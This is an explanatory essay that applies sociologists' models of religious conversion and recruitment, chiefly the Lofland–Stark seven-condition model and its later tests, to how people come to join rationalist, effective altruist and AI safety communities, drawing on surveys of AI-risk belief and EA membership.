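# How people join and leave AI risk communities: conversion and deconversion models applied

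## The communities, and three ways of joining them

AI extinction risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence kills all or nearly all humans. For about twenty years, many of the people most worried about it have gathered in three overlapping communities: the rationalist community, effective altruism and the AI safety community. Some newcomers change their jobs, cities and friends as well as their opinions, and some of them later leave. Sociologists of religion have long studied how people join and leave other groups, which they call conversion and deconversion, and their models predict who joins and by what steps. Testing those predictions on people who worry about AI requires care about what "joining" means, because the word covers several changes that can happen separately.

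### Three communities and a shared worry

The rationalist community grew out of blogs. Overcoming Bias, a blog about errors in human reasoning, began in November 2006, with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher, and the economist Robin Hanson as its main writers. In February 2009, according to the community's own *History of Less Wrong*, Yudkowsky's posts provided the first material for a new group blog, LessWrong. The movement that formed around it has no membership list. According to Wikipedia's article *Rationalist community*, its common interests are probability, effective altruism, transhumanism (the use of technology to surpass human limits) and the danger from AI, and it is most active in the San Francisco Bay Area, where many members share houses.

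Worry about AI came before the community did. Yudkowsky had been working on AI safety directly and making less progress than he wanted. According to the version of *History of Less Wrong* on LessWrong's sister site, the Alignment Forum, he turned to teaching rationality because he thought safety research required those skills, and he hoped to create a lasting culture that would let him keep finding and training new safety researchers. LessWrong was therefore partly a recruiting effort from the start.

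Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing most good. The page for Ord and MacAskill's *Opening Keynote at the EAG San Francisco 2016* dates its beginning to 2009, when the two Oxford philosophers helped to found Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their income to effective charities. A careers organisation, 80,000 Hours, followed in 2011. The movement's name came later, partly because the two organisations needed a legal umbrella. MacAskill recalls in *The history of the term 'effective altruism'* that on 5 December 2011 about seventeen people voted to call this umbrella the "Centre for Effective Altruism", over alternatives such as "Rational Altruist Community" and "Big Visions Network", and did not expect the public ever to see the name.

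The early effective altruism movement focused mainly on poverty. Concern about extinction reached it partly through an argument and partly through acquaintance. In a 2003 paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that the future could hold an enormous number of happy lives, so even a delay in reaching it would lose a great deal of value, and extinction would lose all of it. The EA Forum's *History of effective altruism* lists this paper as an influence on many members who prioritise extinction risks. Wikipedia's article *Effective altruism* describes several circles that began to converge in the late 2000s. These included people who evaluated charities, people who pledged money or planned careers, and a circle around LessWrong, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

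The movement's surveys show the change in priorities. In 2015 global health and poverty led every other cause by a clear margin. Pedersen and Moss (2025), in *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, analysed about 1,850 responses and found that AI risks had drawn level with it. Thirty-five per cent of respondents called AI risks a top priority, and 30 per cent said the same of global health and poverty.

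The AI safety community, the loosest of the three, consists of the researchers, policy workers and campaigners who try to reduce harm from advanced AI. It has no founding date and no single website. MIRI belongs to both this community and the rationalist one, and many effective altruists work in AI safety. Other members come from ordinary computer science and have no tie to either movement.

By late 2026 the worry has spread far beyond all of these circles. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73 per cent of Americans were concerned about a potential threat from AI to human survival. Stricter wording gives a lower number. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reported a survey of 3,008 registered US voters from May and June, in which 27 per cent thought it likely that humanity would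 go extinct because of AI. Growth since 2023 has also been uneven. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the worried share rose from 42 to 61 per cent among American liberals but went from 45 to 44 among conservatives. Even on the stricter wording, tens of millions of Americans now hold the belief, and very few of them can have attended a rationalist meetup.

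### Belief, belonging and commitment

Someone who "gets into AI safety" may have done any of three things. They may have accepted the belief that AI extinction risk is real and serious. They may have come to belong to a community, taking part in its life and seeing themselves as a member. Or they may have made a commitment by giving a career or a good deal of money to the cause. Three invented cases show how these can occur separately.

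A professor of machine learning spends a winter reading the arguments about AI extinction risk, checks them against what she knows of her own systems, and concludes that the chance of catastrophe this century is about one in ten. She says so if a student asks. She holds the belief, but she goes on working on medical imaging, attends no meetings and gives no money.

A donor gives a tenth of his salary to malaria charities and hosts the monthly dinner of his city's EA group. Most of his close friends come from the group. He thinks the talk about AI is science fiction and says so at the dinners, where nobody minds very much. He belongs to the community, but he does not believe in the danger from AI and gives no money to reduce it.

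An engineer takes a job at an AI safety organisation because finding out what goes on inside a neural network is the most interesting work available to her. She has no settled view about extinction and finds the question a little embarrassing, and her friends come from climbing. But she spends forty hours a week on AI safety, so a count of people who have made it their career would include her.

Surveys have found people like both the professor and the donor. Like the professor, 25 per cent of voters in Jain's survey thought extinction likely but did not name AI as one of their two most important issues. Only 6 per cent named AI, and roughly 2 per cent both named it and expected extinction. Even naming AI as a top issue is a much smaller step than changing career. Pedersen and Moss asked respondents to divide EA's resources between broad groups of causes, and some, like the donor, gave nothing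 to the group that covers the long-term future and global catastrophes.

In *Book Review* (2019), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson candidly describes growing closer to the rationalist community while still unsure about AI risk. He had known Hanson since about 2004 and Yudkowsky since about 2006 but had never considered himself a rationalist. He disliked what he saw as the group's "cultier aspects" and thought climate change was the more urgent danger. Then, in 2014, a personal comment on his blog drew a storm of criticism, and the rationalist blogger Scott Alexander wrote a long defence of him. Aaronson observed that the affair could give him no new information about the likelihood of a dangerous AI, but it did show him who his friends were. He also gave intellectual reasons for moving closer, including the rapid progress of machine learning and some interesting research papers on AI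 risk. Yet at the end of the review he still did not know whether the risk was worth worrying about, in his lifetime or in the next 500 years. One reader objected in the comments that friendship and good blog posts were fine reasons to join a social club but weak reasons to join an intellectual movement. The objection has little force against Aaronson, because by his own account he had mostly joined a social club.

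The three changes tend to go together. In the EA Survey, respondents who described themselves as highly engaged with EA wanted 38.9 per cent of EA's resources to go to long-term causes, against 29.7 per cent among the less engaged, and they also rated AI risks higher. A survey taken at one moment cannot show why. Deep involvement may persuade people, persuaded people may become more involved, or unpersuaded people may drift away and stop answering surveys. Each explanation needs its own evidence, and evidence about one kind of joining is easily mistaken for evidence about another.

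### Conversion, recruitment and alternation

Sociologists ran into the same difficulty with religious groups and developed a vocabulary for it. The usual starting point is *Becoming a World-Saver* (Lofland and Stark, 1965), a study of a small sect on the American West Coast. The sect was the first US outpost of the Unification Church, and its members expected the world to return to the conditions of Eden by 1967. The study proposed a model of seven accumulating conditions for conversion, which it defined as giving up one ordered view of the world for another. As Lofland and Stark noted, this definition excludes the believer who already accepts a doctrine and one day begins to take it seriously, although Christian writers often call that conversion too. If one of Jain's unconcerned voters suddenly became frightened and quit her job to campaign, she would not count as a convert, because she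 would not have exchanged one view of the world for another.

Lofland and Stark used a different pair of terms for that second kind of change. A verbal convert professes the belief, and core members accept this as sincere, but the convert takes no active part. A total convert also gives time, energy and money. These terms fit much of what happens around AI risk, but both apply only to people who hold the belief, so neither describes the engineer, who takes part without it.

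Her experience was recruitment, which means joining a group whether or not one's view of the world changes. In the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society's *Conversion*, the sociologist James Richardson explains that conversion refers more to beliefs and recruitment more to participation. Researchers have often treated the two as the same. In *What Have We Learned From Process Models Of Conversion?*, Greil and Rudy (1984) reviewed ten case studies and complained that most assumed anyone who had joined had also changed their outlook, so supposed studies of converts were really studies of recruits. They cited research on the Hare Krishna movement suggesting that people could commit to taking part well before they understood or accepted its teaching. Balch (1980) went further in *Looking Behind the Scenes in a Religious Cult*, after observing a UFO group as a participant. Balch concluded that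 the members' startling changes of behaviour came from learning a role quickly, with no deep change in personality, values or beliefs. Greil and Rudy add that active members of that group continued to have doubts about what its leaders taught.

Alternation is a milder change of outlook than conversion and builds on what a person already believed. The sociologist Richard Travisano drew this distinction, and Greil and Rudy compare alternation to a variation on a theme and conversion to a new melody. Peter Berger, who coined the word "alternation", used it for a near-total transformation of identity, as Karlenzig records in *Alternation*, but Travisano's sense is the useful one here.

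The professor is a case of alternation at most. She already believed that machines could become very capable and that complicated systems fail in ways their designers did not foresee, and she has drawn one further conclusion from those beliefs. Conversion would be the right word if she had come to judge everything else by the risk, so that she stopped saving for retirement, reconsidered having children, and looked back on her earlier career as a kind of sleep. That would be true even if she had still never met a rationalist. *The Convert as a Social Type* (Snow and Machalek, 1983) describes conversion as this sort of change, in which a person's whole framework for interpreting experience is replaced by another. It also warns against treating membership as a sign of conversion, since people belong to the same group in different ways and with different degrees of commitment.

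EA recruited the donor. If he already gave to charity and has only learned to choose charities by evidence, his outlook on giving, not on AI, has undergone an alternation. The engineer's employer recruited her, and her worldview has not changed.

Alternation and conversion are hard to tell apart in practice. Snow and Machalek object that nobody has said how much change counts as conversion. Greil and Rudy, who classified five of their ten groups as each kind, found this the hardest of their classifications and had little confidence in some of the results. The two are probably even harder to tell apart in AI risk communities, because so many newcomers already trust science, work with computers and enjoy arguments about probability. Most of their changes of mind are probably not full conversions.

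### Why the models come from the study of religion

Sociologists of religion have studied how people come to hold beliefs that their neighbours find strange more than anyone else has. According to Richardson, conversion has been a dominant theme of their field for decades, largely because of the new religions that spread in the 1960s and 1970s. These groups were small, held unusual doctrines and constantly needed new members, and researchers could watch people join them. No comparable body of work exists on people who adopt beliefs about technology.

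The models can be used without assuming that rationalists or effective altruists have a religion. The definition of conversion doesn't mention a god, and Lofland and Stark's first example is a move from Catholicism to communism. Snow and Machalek use the Italian writer Ignazio Silone, who converted to communism, to illustrate how converts reshape their past. Some critics and former members call the rationalist community cult-like. That is a claim about how the group treats people, and it needs evidence of that treatment, since a resemblance in how newcomers join would not establish it.

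The models also don't imply that joiners are gullible or unwell. Early researchers tended to assume that something was wrong with people who sought out religion, and popular accounts turned this assumption into the theory of brainwashing. Richardson describes how that theory was undermined by fieldwork, which found that recruits to the new religions mostly acted of their own accord, weighed alternatives, and negotiated over what they would have to do and believe. Whether a belief is true is a separate question, as is whether the way a person came to it should count against it.

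A more serious doubt is whether the model applies to belief in AI extinction risk today. Lofland and Stark studied one small group whose doctrine was obscure and, to most people, disreputable. They thought their model might suggest the rudiments of a general account of conversion to views of that kind, but they left open whether it would hold for shifts between widely held ones. Belief in AI extinction risk has gone from obscure to widely held within two decades. A reader of Overcoming Bias who accepted it in 2007 was adopting an opinion that few people had heard of. In 2026 the same reader would be agreeing with about a quarter of American voters, and might need neither a crisis nor new friends to be persuaded.

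## The Lofland–Stark model and how it has fared in later studies

The sect that Lofland and Stark studied had twenty-one converts in America in mid-1963. Its missionary, whom they give the pseudonym Miss Lee, had been a professor of social welfare in Seoul. She had come to a university town in the Pacific Northwest in 1959 to spread the teaching of a Korean who proclaimed himself the Lord of the Second Advent. They call him "Mr. Chang", a pseudonym for Sun Myung Moon, the leader of the Unification Church. In two years Miss Lee won five wholly committed followers. After two women left their husbands and children for the sect, local opinion turned against it, and in December 1960 it moved to a large West Coast city.

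Converts typically shared houses and flats, took menial jobs, and put their wages into a common fund that supported Miss Lee as a full-time leader. They spent their free time looking for more converts. Lofland and Stark drew on observation from inside the group between early 1962 and mid-1963, and on interviews with converts, their families and workmates, and people who had taken an interest but gone no further. They had full information on 15 of the 21 converts, and all 15 fitted the model, which is unsurprising because they had built it from these same people.

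### Seven conditions in a funnel

The sect wanted to convert all of America. Lofland and Stark pictured conversion as a funnel in which seven conditions, one after another, narrow this pool to a handful of people. Three of the conditions are predisposing, so they describe the person before any contact with the group. The person feels a lasting tension, tends to see problems in religious terms, and has become a religious seeker. The other four are situational. The person meets the group at a turning point in life, forms an emotional bond with a member, has no outside ties strong enough to prevent joining, and spends a lot of time with committed believers.

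Lofland and Stark took this "value-added" logic from the sociologist Neil Smelser. A condition begins to matter only once the earlier ones are in place, no matter when it first arose. A woman may have been friends with a member for ten years, but in this model the friendship contributes to her conversion only once she is already searching and has reached a turning point.

Sociologists had usually explained joiners by their frustrations and backgrounds alone, which Lofland and Stark thought badly incomplete. Many people who met the first three conditions got to know members and never converted. Lofland and Stark argued that the first six conditions are enough to produce a verbal convert, and that the seventh turns a verbal convert into a total one. Four people whom the core members accepted as converts were only verbal converts. Snow and Machalek list the 1965 paper among the studies that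 treat membership as a sign of conversion. That is a little unfair, since these four were accepted as converts but took no active part in the group.

Lofland and Stark make the strong claim that each of their seven conditions seems necessary for conversion and that together they seem sufficient. One genuine convert who lacked a condition would show that it is not necessary. To test sufficiency, a researcher would have to find people who met all seven conditions and see whether any of them failed to convert. Lofland and Stark describe several people who dropped out along the way but do not count them. Their sample of fifteen converts is also very small. Even if it had been random, finding a condition in all fifteen would be compatible with nearly one in five converts in general lacking it. A condition can also be necessary without helping to predict who will convert, if most people who never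 convert meet it too.

### The two main reassessments

Richardson calls the Lofland–Stark model the most-cited conversion model in the social sciences. In the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society, he writes that it was appealing partly because it combined the older search for troubles that push people into religion with a newer interest in how newcomers and members interact. But most scholars who used the model simply sorted their material under its seven headings.

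Snow and Phillips (1980), in *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model*, gave the model a harder test using the American branch of Nichiren Shoshu, a Japanese Buddhist movement whose members chant to a small sacred scroll and try to persuade others to do the same. Snow spent a year and a half in the movement as a nominal convert and attended meetings about three nights a week. Not everyone he met knew that he was a researcher. He interviewed fifteen core members at length. He and Phillips also drew a random sample of 504 testimonies that members had published in the movement's newspaper between 1966 and 1974. They used all 504 to count the problems that converts remembered, but only 330 contained enough information for the other measures.

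The newspaper was partly a recruiting aid, so its testimonies came mostly from committed members who had successes to report. Such a sample suits a study of total converts, but the recruiting purpose also gave the writers a reason to portray their earlier lives as bleak.

Greil and Rudy used ten case studies by other researchers, all the ones they knew of that had some information on each of the seven conditions. The groups included Hare Krishna, a UFO group and the Mormons, as well as the Unification Church as described in the original study. For each group, Greil and Rudy judged whether each condition held. They acknowledged two weaknesses in this procedure. The model concerns individuals, but the studies described whole groups, as if everyone in a group had joined for the same reasons and changed in the same way. Each researcher had also defined the conditions differently. The counts that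 follow therefore reflect Greil and Rudy's judgements about groups.

### Tension, outlook and seekership

Tension, the first condition, is a lasting and keenly felt gap between the life a person imagines and the life they have. Elmer, one of the early converts, thought of himself as an intellectual and an inventor. He had failed at two colleges and collected a large library that he could barely read, and he was gathering materials to build a tiny helicopter for herding cattle. Other converts longed for wealth, a happier marriage or a special mission from God. Lofland and Stark conceded that an outsider would not find these troubles extraordinary and that many people live with worse. They thought the converts differed from most people in feeling their problems more sharply and for longer.

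In the 504 testimonies Snow and Phillips studied, 69 per cent of converts mentioned having had a "spiritual" problem such as meaninglessness or lack of direction, and the average convert listed about three problems of various kinds. But Snow and Phillips had no comparison group, and they pointed out that Lofland and Stark had none either. People who never join a group also have problems. In a 1957 University of Michigan survey of American adults, roughly 41 per cent reported marital problems, 75 per cent had met problems in raising their children, and 19 per cent had at some time felt on the verge of a nervous breakdown. These figures can't be compared directly with the testimonies, whose writers chose what to mention, but they do show that a list of people's problems would not identify future converts.

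A second, more fundamental objection is that some of the testimonies describe problems the writer discovered only after joining. One young man had thought he was "pretty cool" but decided, after chanting for a while, that he had been "a total loser". Another did not feel that he had been burdened by problems until after he had joined and they were solved.

Snow and Phillips explain this with the philosopher George Herbert Mead's idea that people keep reconstructing their past from the standpoint of the present. Converts acquire a new way of interpreting experience and apply it to their own lives, so they use the group's terms to describe the years before they joined. The misery they report may therefore be a product of the conversion. This effect, called retrospective reconstruction, affects every study that relies on converts' memories.

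The argument shows only that testimony alone cannot settle whether tension came before conversion. A man who really had been miserable might have written the same testimony as one who had been content.

Max Heirich's 1977 study of Catholic Pentecostals supplied the missing comparison by including a matched sample of people who had not become involved in the movement. Greil and Rudy report that many people in both groups described high levels of tension. Snow and Phillips took this as further evidence that tension is not a precondition for conversion. They also noticed that Heirich's Pentecostals seemed less inclined than the Buddhists they had studied to describe the past as full of problems, and they preferred to explain the difference by what each movement taught its members to see. They may be right, but their explanation is hard to test with more testimonies because it can account for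 both troubled and ordinary pasts.

A better test is to measure people before they convert. Hui, Cheung and colleagues did this in *In Search of the Psychological Antecedents and Consequences of Christian Conversion*, which followed a group of Chinese participants for three years. According to PsyPost (2018), 455 of them were not Christians at the start, and 46 of those had converted by the end. The researchers found no evidence that psychological symptoms, personality or values predicted who would convert, though the converts' anxiety and stress fell over the period. With only 46 converts, the study could have missed a modest effect, and Christianity is far more conventional than Miss Lee's sect. But the study had a comparison group and did not rely on converts' unreliable memories, and its results do not support tension as a predictor of conversion.

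Greil and Rudy cite one contrary result, from the psychiatrist Marc Galanter. He found that people attending a Unification Church workshop scored lower on well-being than a matched group of non-members. Since Galanter tested people who had already come to a workshop, unhappiness may help explain who attends, but there is little evidence for a general rule that people must suffer before they convert.

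The second condition is a religious way of looking at problems. Lofland and Stark thought that someone in distress might interpret it psychiatrically, politically or religiously, and that the first two interpretations lead away from conversion. One former soldier went back and forth between the sect's headquarters and the psychiatric ward of a veterans' hospital, unable to decide whether his trouble was religious or psychiatric. Those who converted knew surprisingly little about psychiatric or political explanations. They had given up on ordinary churches but still saw religious meaning in events.

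Of the 330 Buddhist converts whom Snow and Phillips could classify, only 22 per cent had had a religious outlook before converting. Another 35 per cent had looked to drugs, alcohol, diet, exercise or other physical remedies, 12 per cent to therapy and 10 per cent to politics. The remaining 21 per cent were self-described hippies, street people and drifters. One 23-year-old woman had considered herself a political revolutionary and came to think that the real revolution was in herself.

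Greil and Rudy suspected that the study's measures had made a prior religious outlook hard to detect. In most of their other cases, the converts had leaned towards the group's ideas before meeting it. More than 95 per cent of the recruits to the Levites, a Mormon breakaway group, already saw problems in religious terms, and two-thirds of the members of an occult church had read at least one book on the occult. Greil and Rudy gave this little weight, because people join movements whose ideas make sense to them and one can find something in common between almost any two world views. In cases of alternation, the overlap exists by definition. For the same reason, finding that people who accept AI extinction risk already liked science and arguments about probability would prove very little.

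Seekership is the third condition. All the converts had come to see themselves as searching for a satisfactory system of religious meaning, and all had acted on this. One man attended a Religious Science service in the morning and a fundamentalist one in the evening. Converts needed to share only the sect's general beliefs that spirits intervene in the world and that everything that exists has a purpose. Most of them began to expect a sudden end of the age only when they converted.

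The evidence on seekership in Nichiren Shoshu is the same 22 per cent. Snow and Phillips grouped people with a religious outlook together with people who called themselves religious searchers, so the figure counts against both conditions but is only one finding. They also quote Lofland, who later conceded that people who had not been religious at all were joining movements like the Unification Church "in noticeable numbers".

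Greil and Rudy found seekership in six of their ten groups, but many of these seekers were far from desperate. Recruits to the UFO group called themselves metaphysical seekers and were comfortable in the role, and recruits to the Divine Light Mission, which followed an Indian guru, searched rather casually. If seeking amounts to relaxed curiosity, it could often precede conversion without great unhappiness.

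### Turning points

The fourth condition is a turning point, and it is the first to concern the person's encounter with the group rather than their background. A turning point is a moment when an old course of life has ended, failed or been interrupted, and the person can or must do something different. Merwin, Elmer's workmate, had just gone bankrupt after the city condemned the building he had bought for a boarding house. Another convert had failed the qualifying examinations for a doctorate. Lofland and Stark argued that such moments make people more aware of their problems and free them from the obligations that had kept them from acting.

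Seventy-two per cent of the Buddhist testimonies included a possible turning point, such as losing a job, a divorce, military service or dropping out of school, which seems to support the model. Snow and Phillips raised the share to about 93 per cent by adding the hippies and wanderers, but they distrusted this figure because almost any moment can count as a turning point if one defines the term loosely enough.

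Converts rarely used the phrase "turning point" for a divorce or a lost job. They used it for a moment when they felt at one with the movement, which usually came after they had joined. One woman felt as if she had been born again when the movement's leader waved in her direction and gave her a "V" sign at a 1974 convention in San Diego. Snow and Phillips concluded that a turning point may be a product and symbol of conversion, and need not be one of its causes.

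Their conclusion applies better to how converts interpret events than to the events themselves. A new world view may change how a man feels about his bankruptcy but not when it happened. Greil and Rudy likewise would sooner believe a convert who recalls having just moved to San Francisco than one who recalls the move as a time of great tension. Dates and addresses can be checked, but they don't provide a comparison with people who did not convert. Lofland and Stark's converts were mostly under 35, an age at which people often finish courses, change jobs and move house. Neither Lofland and Stark nor Snow and Phillips counted how many people of the same age had reached a similar point and joined nothing.

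### Friends inside the group

The fifth condition is an affective bond with at least one member, formed before the newcomer accepts the doctrine. Personal ties linked the first American converts in a chain. Miss Lee befriended Bertha, who had just moved to the area. Bertha spent her days with two neighbours, Minnie Mae and Alice. Alice was married to Merwin, who worked with Elmer.

Lester, a graduate student in linguistics and the most intellectual of the converts, became strongly attached to Miss Lee. For some weeks after turning his life over to her, he kept asking her questions and closing what he called the holes in her teaching. From cases like his, Lofland and Stark concluded that final conversion was "coming to accept the opinions of one's friends".

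The most quoted result of Snow and Phillips's study is its breakdown of who recruited 330 Nichiren Shoshu converts. Friends had recruited 58 per cent and relatives another 24 per cent, so 82 per cent came in through someone they already knew. The other 18 per cent had joined after an approach in the street, and Snow's impression was that such recruits went on to convert only if they made a friend in the group. Only two of the fifteen core members of Snow's own chanting group had met the movement through strangers.

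This evidence is more reliable than the evidence on tension, because a convert is unlikely to misremember who first brought them to a meeting. Still, the 82 per cent describes how converts arrived, not how likely a member's friend was to join. To estimate that likelihood, Snow and Phillips would have needed to count the friends who were invited and said no. People also hear about jobs, restaurants and dentists from friends, so this route is not specific to conversion.

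Greil and Rudy found that bonds were important in eight of the ten groups. The exceptions were the Mormons and the UFO group, whose recruits almost never made close friends among the members before joining. Snow and Phillips had already argued that the UFO recruits held their metaphysical world view before they met the group, so joining it was not a conversion and could not count against the model. Greil and Rudy said something similar about the Mormons, since the researchers who studied them had given no evidence that anyone's outlook had changed. Each reply is reasonable on its own, but such replies would make the condition impossible to refute if they were used often enough, because anyone who joined without a friend would be counted as not having converted.

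### Friends and family outside it

The sixth condition for conversion is that ties outside the group are absent, or too weak or distant to hold the person back. Some of Miss Lee's converts had recently moved and knew hardly anyone. Others had acquaintances who did not know them well enough to notice what was happening. One German immigrant was deeply attached to his mother, but she was in Germany. He did not write to her about the sect until months after he had accepted its doctrine, and she then disowned him.

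When a close outsider was present and knew what was going on, conversion remained uncertain until the end. A newly married senior at the state university grew close to Lester and Miss Lee and began tentatively to profess the doctrine. His wife struggled to accept it too, but at the sect's gatherings she seemed nervous, embarrassed and even ashamed. One night, just before a prayer meeting, he rushed in and announced in tears that he would have nothing more to do with the group. He still thought the message was probably true, and took months to stop believing it altogether.

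He left the group first and gave up the belief much later. If people left because they had stopped believing, we would expect the opposite order, but this is a single case.

Later studies cast doubt on this condition as a general rule. Snow and Phillips found that joining Nichiren Shoshu often improved relations with outsiders. The movement taught that people's troubles come from their own past actions, so converts stopped blaming their parents and roommates. It also taught them to look after their friendships with non-members, who were all potential recruits, "like freshly sown seeds," as one member put it. James Richardson and his colleagues studied a fundamentalist Christian sect and found that some parents felt positively towards the group and supported their children's involvement.

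Snow and Phillips also cite the 82 per cent figure as evidence here, but it is weak evidence. The friends and relatives who recruited converts were themselves members, so in the 1965 model their ties to converts count as bonds inside the group. The figure does not show how many close friends converts had outside the group.

Greil and Rudy found in their review that outside ties were absent or neutralised in six of the ten groups. Galanter found independent support in the Unification Church itself, where people who considered joining but decided against it had more outside affiliations than those who joined.

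### Daily contact

The last condition, intensive interaction, means daily and even hourly access to committed members. Bertha, Minnie Mae, Alice, Merwin and Elmer had verbally agreed with Miss Lee many months before any of them committed fully to the cause. They did so after she moved into Alice and Merwin's house, a few dozen yards from Bertha and Minnie Mae. When one of them wavered, someone with firmer faith was nearby to explain the doubt as an attack by Satan.

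The German immigrant's older sister took longer to commit, moving from her own apartment into the communal house only after about eleven months of pressure. Within two months of moving, she had gone from lukewarm belief to total dedication, and she later returned to Germany as a missionary.

Snow and Phillips considered intensive interaction with members perhaps the most important factor once a newcomer has met the movement. Their study shows that it does not require a commune, since Nichiren Shoshu members lived in their own homes. A newcomer's recruiter usually became their "Junior Group Leader" and was told to build a warm, close relationship with them. The leader answered questions, visited the newcomer at home to help with the chanting, took them out recruiting and coaxed them to meetings, which the movement held four evenings a week. Members constantly heard that a newcomer who lost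 this link would probably drop out.

It is harder to say what causes what. People who agree to move into a communal house, or to give up four evenings a week, are likely to be more committed already. The definitions also overlap, since a total convert is someone who gives the group a great deal of time, most of it spent with other members. The German sister's case is good evidence against a purely circular reading, because her attitude changed so soon after she moved. But a handful of such stories cannot show how many people moved in, stayed lukewarm and left.

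Greil and Rudy write that intensive interaction was important in all ten groups, but their table records "no evidence" for the Mormons. They also counted the UFO group, which did not encourage members to spend much time with one another, because it demanded that members make the group's goals the centre of their lives. That demand is evidence of commitment rather than contact, so only eight of the ten cases fit without stretching the definition.

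### Two types of group

Some conditions held in certain groups and failed in others, and Greil and Rudy saw a pattern in the failures. They sorted the ten groups by whether the public looked down on membership and by whether joining meant a sharp break with previous roles, such as leaving a job, a course or a family. Both criteria split the groups the same way. Five were stigmatised and required such a break: the Unification Church, Hare Krishna, the Divine Light Mission, the UFO group and a commune of young Christians. The other five were respectable and let members carry on with ordinary life: Nichiren Shoshu, the Mormons, the Levites, a Christian residence called Crusade House and an occult church with middle-class members.

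Sorting Greil and Rudy's judgements by type gives these counts.

| Condition | Stigmatised, role-breaking groups (of 5) | Respectable, role-preserving groups (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Seekership | 5 | 1 |
| Outside ties absent or neutralised | 5 | 1 |
| Affective bonds with members | 4 | 4 |
| Intensive interaction | 5 | 4, with no evidence for the fifth |

The occult church is the only exception in the first two rows. Its members faced little pressure to give up outside friends, and they seem never to have had many.

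Greil and Rudy explain the seekership row by how people come across a group. Members of a respectable group still work and study among outsiders, so a person with no particular interest can come across it through a colleague or a cousin. A group that has withdrawn from ordinary life is harder to find by chance, so those who find it have more often been looking.

They give two reasons why converts' outside ties may weaken. A convert who leaves a job and a family loses touch with coworkers and relatives. And a group whose beliefs or way of life the public finds strange may have to keep its members away from old friends who would argue them out of it. Snow and Phillips had proposed much the same explanation for the difference between the Buddhists they studied and Miss Lee's sect.

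The split is almost too clean, given that Greil and Rudy classified the ten cases from other people's books and articles and knew which groups were which when they judged the conditions. The pattern is still the most useful result of the tests because it indicates where the full model should apply. An AI risk group whose members keep their jobs and see their families at weekends belongs with the Levites and the Buddhists, and it should be able to recruit people who were not searching for anything and who lose no friends by joining. If a group asks its members to give up their former lives and outsiders think it sinister, all seven conditions are worth checking.

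### Lofland's protest, and what survives

Lofland did not think the model should be applied to other movements. According to Breschel's encyclopedia entry *Lofland, John*, he maintained that he had offered it as an example of how to build a model for one particular movement. In 1978 he complained that too many researchers were applying his model instead of developing their own. Greil and Rudy accept this and add that he and Stark had never claimed to describe conversion in general.

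Lofland's early writings are less consistent about whether the model generalises. In the 1965 paper, he and Stark warned that it may have few features that generalise, then in the next sentence recommended it as a reasonable starting point for studying other kinds of groups. Snow and Phillips report that Lofland called its application "universal" in his book on the sect, published the following year. Researchers who applied the model to other groups therefore had some encouragement from him.

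Lofland himself later criticized the model. In *Becoming a World-Saver Revisited* (1977), he went back to the same movement with material from a decade later and called the original model "antiinteractionist". He urged researchers to look instead at "how people go about converting themselves". In 1981, he and Norman Skonovd described six typical patterns of conversion, which they called motifs, in place of a single sequence.

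Zinnbauer and Pargament (1998) judged that models like Lofland and Stark's have had limited success in predicting who will convert. In *Religious Conversion of Adolescents*, Kox, Meeus and Hart (1991) tested the model on 92 Dutch adolescents and found its seven conditions fairly adequate as a list but inadequate as an account of the process. Religious groups attracted the adolescents by offering a new perspective that freed them from their own problems, and a satisfying circle of people. The appeal of relief from personal problems is a reason not to drop tension from the model entirely.

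Of the model's conditions, affective bonds and intensive interaction have received the most support from later studies. Snow and Phillips thought conversion of any kind highly improbable without them. Greil and Rudy agreed, and proposed that researchers stop looking for a standard sequence and instead study how groups arrange contact between newcomers and members. In their view, conversion means coming to see the world as one's new companions do. They did not consider this process specifically religious, and expected it to work the same way in any group that tries to change its members' identities.

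Lofland and Stark concluded their paper by saying that Miss Lee's sect had few, if any, advantages over its rivals in what it offered the people who joined. It happened to be there to make its case, form friendships and keep people close. If AI risk communities grow in the same way, some of their members might have committed to another cause had they met other people first.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who joined a group. The model requires a bond with a believer even for verbal conversion, so it does not allow for someone who changes worldview by reading a book alone. Studies of chanting groups and communes were unlikely to find such people, because a count of members leaves out believers who never attend.

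## Seekers and turning points: who is open to the message

Surveys of effective altruists have the same limitation. They are the best evidence on how people enter AI risk communities, but they describe entry to effective altruism (EA), which often comes before any belief about AI. Earlier rounds of the EA Survey found that about 60 per cent of members who put the long-term future first had previously prioritised another cause. Someone who came to worry about AI extinction risk on their own, from a book or a news story, may never see the questionnaire.

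The first four conditions of the Lofland–Stark model also need adapting to AI risk communities. Tension can mean wanting to do good but not knowing how, and the religious outlook can become a habit of trusting argument and numbers. Seekership can mean looking for a high-impact career or a better way to think. A turning point can be starting or finishing university, or changing jobs. These adaptations are loose, and many final-year students who never join anything would meet all four conditions.

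### Good intentions and a head for numbers

An online survey of 938 New York University students suggests that the wish to do good is common. After reading a one-page introduction to EA, 43 per cent said they could imagine changing career to do the most good possible, and 63 per cent said they could imagine giving a tenth of their income to the most effective charities, though the researchers called the second figure completely implausible. Only 2.3 per cent clicked on a link to the site where they could sign up for an EA newsletter, and at most two people signed up. A professed wish to do good is too common to predict who will join. The researchers did not ask whether students felt at a loss about how to act on that wish, which would be closer to what Lofland and Stark meant by tension.

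The evidence on outlook is better. The same team used two scales, one measuring how much a person cares about effectiveness and the other how widely their altruism extends. In an earlier study, 81 per cent of 226 effective altruists scored high on both, compared with 12 per cent of the New York students and 14 per cent of a general American sample. Another study compared people who had taken the Giving What We Can pledge with controls from the same countries. Kara-Yakoubian (2024), in *People who pledge 10% of their income to charity*, reported that the pledgers were more open-minded and more morally expansive. They also had a greater "need for cognition", or enjoyment of thinking, according to *Other data*, a collection of research on donors.

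Wide moral concern is not unique to EA. *Mapping the Moral Architecture of Effective and Extraordinary Altruism* compared effective altruists with other unusually altruistic people and with ordinary controls. Both groups of altruists had wider moral concern than the controls, but the effective altruists stood out for their utilitarian principles, including a greater willingness to accept harm to some people for the benefit of more.

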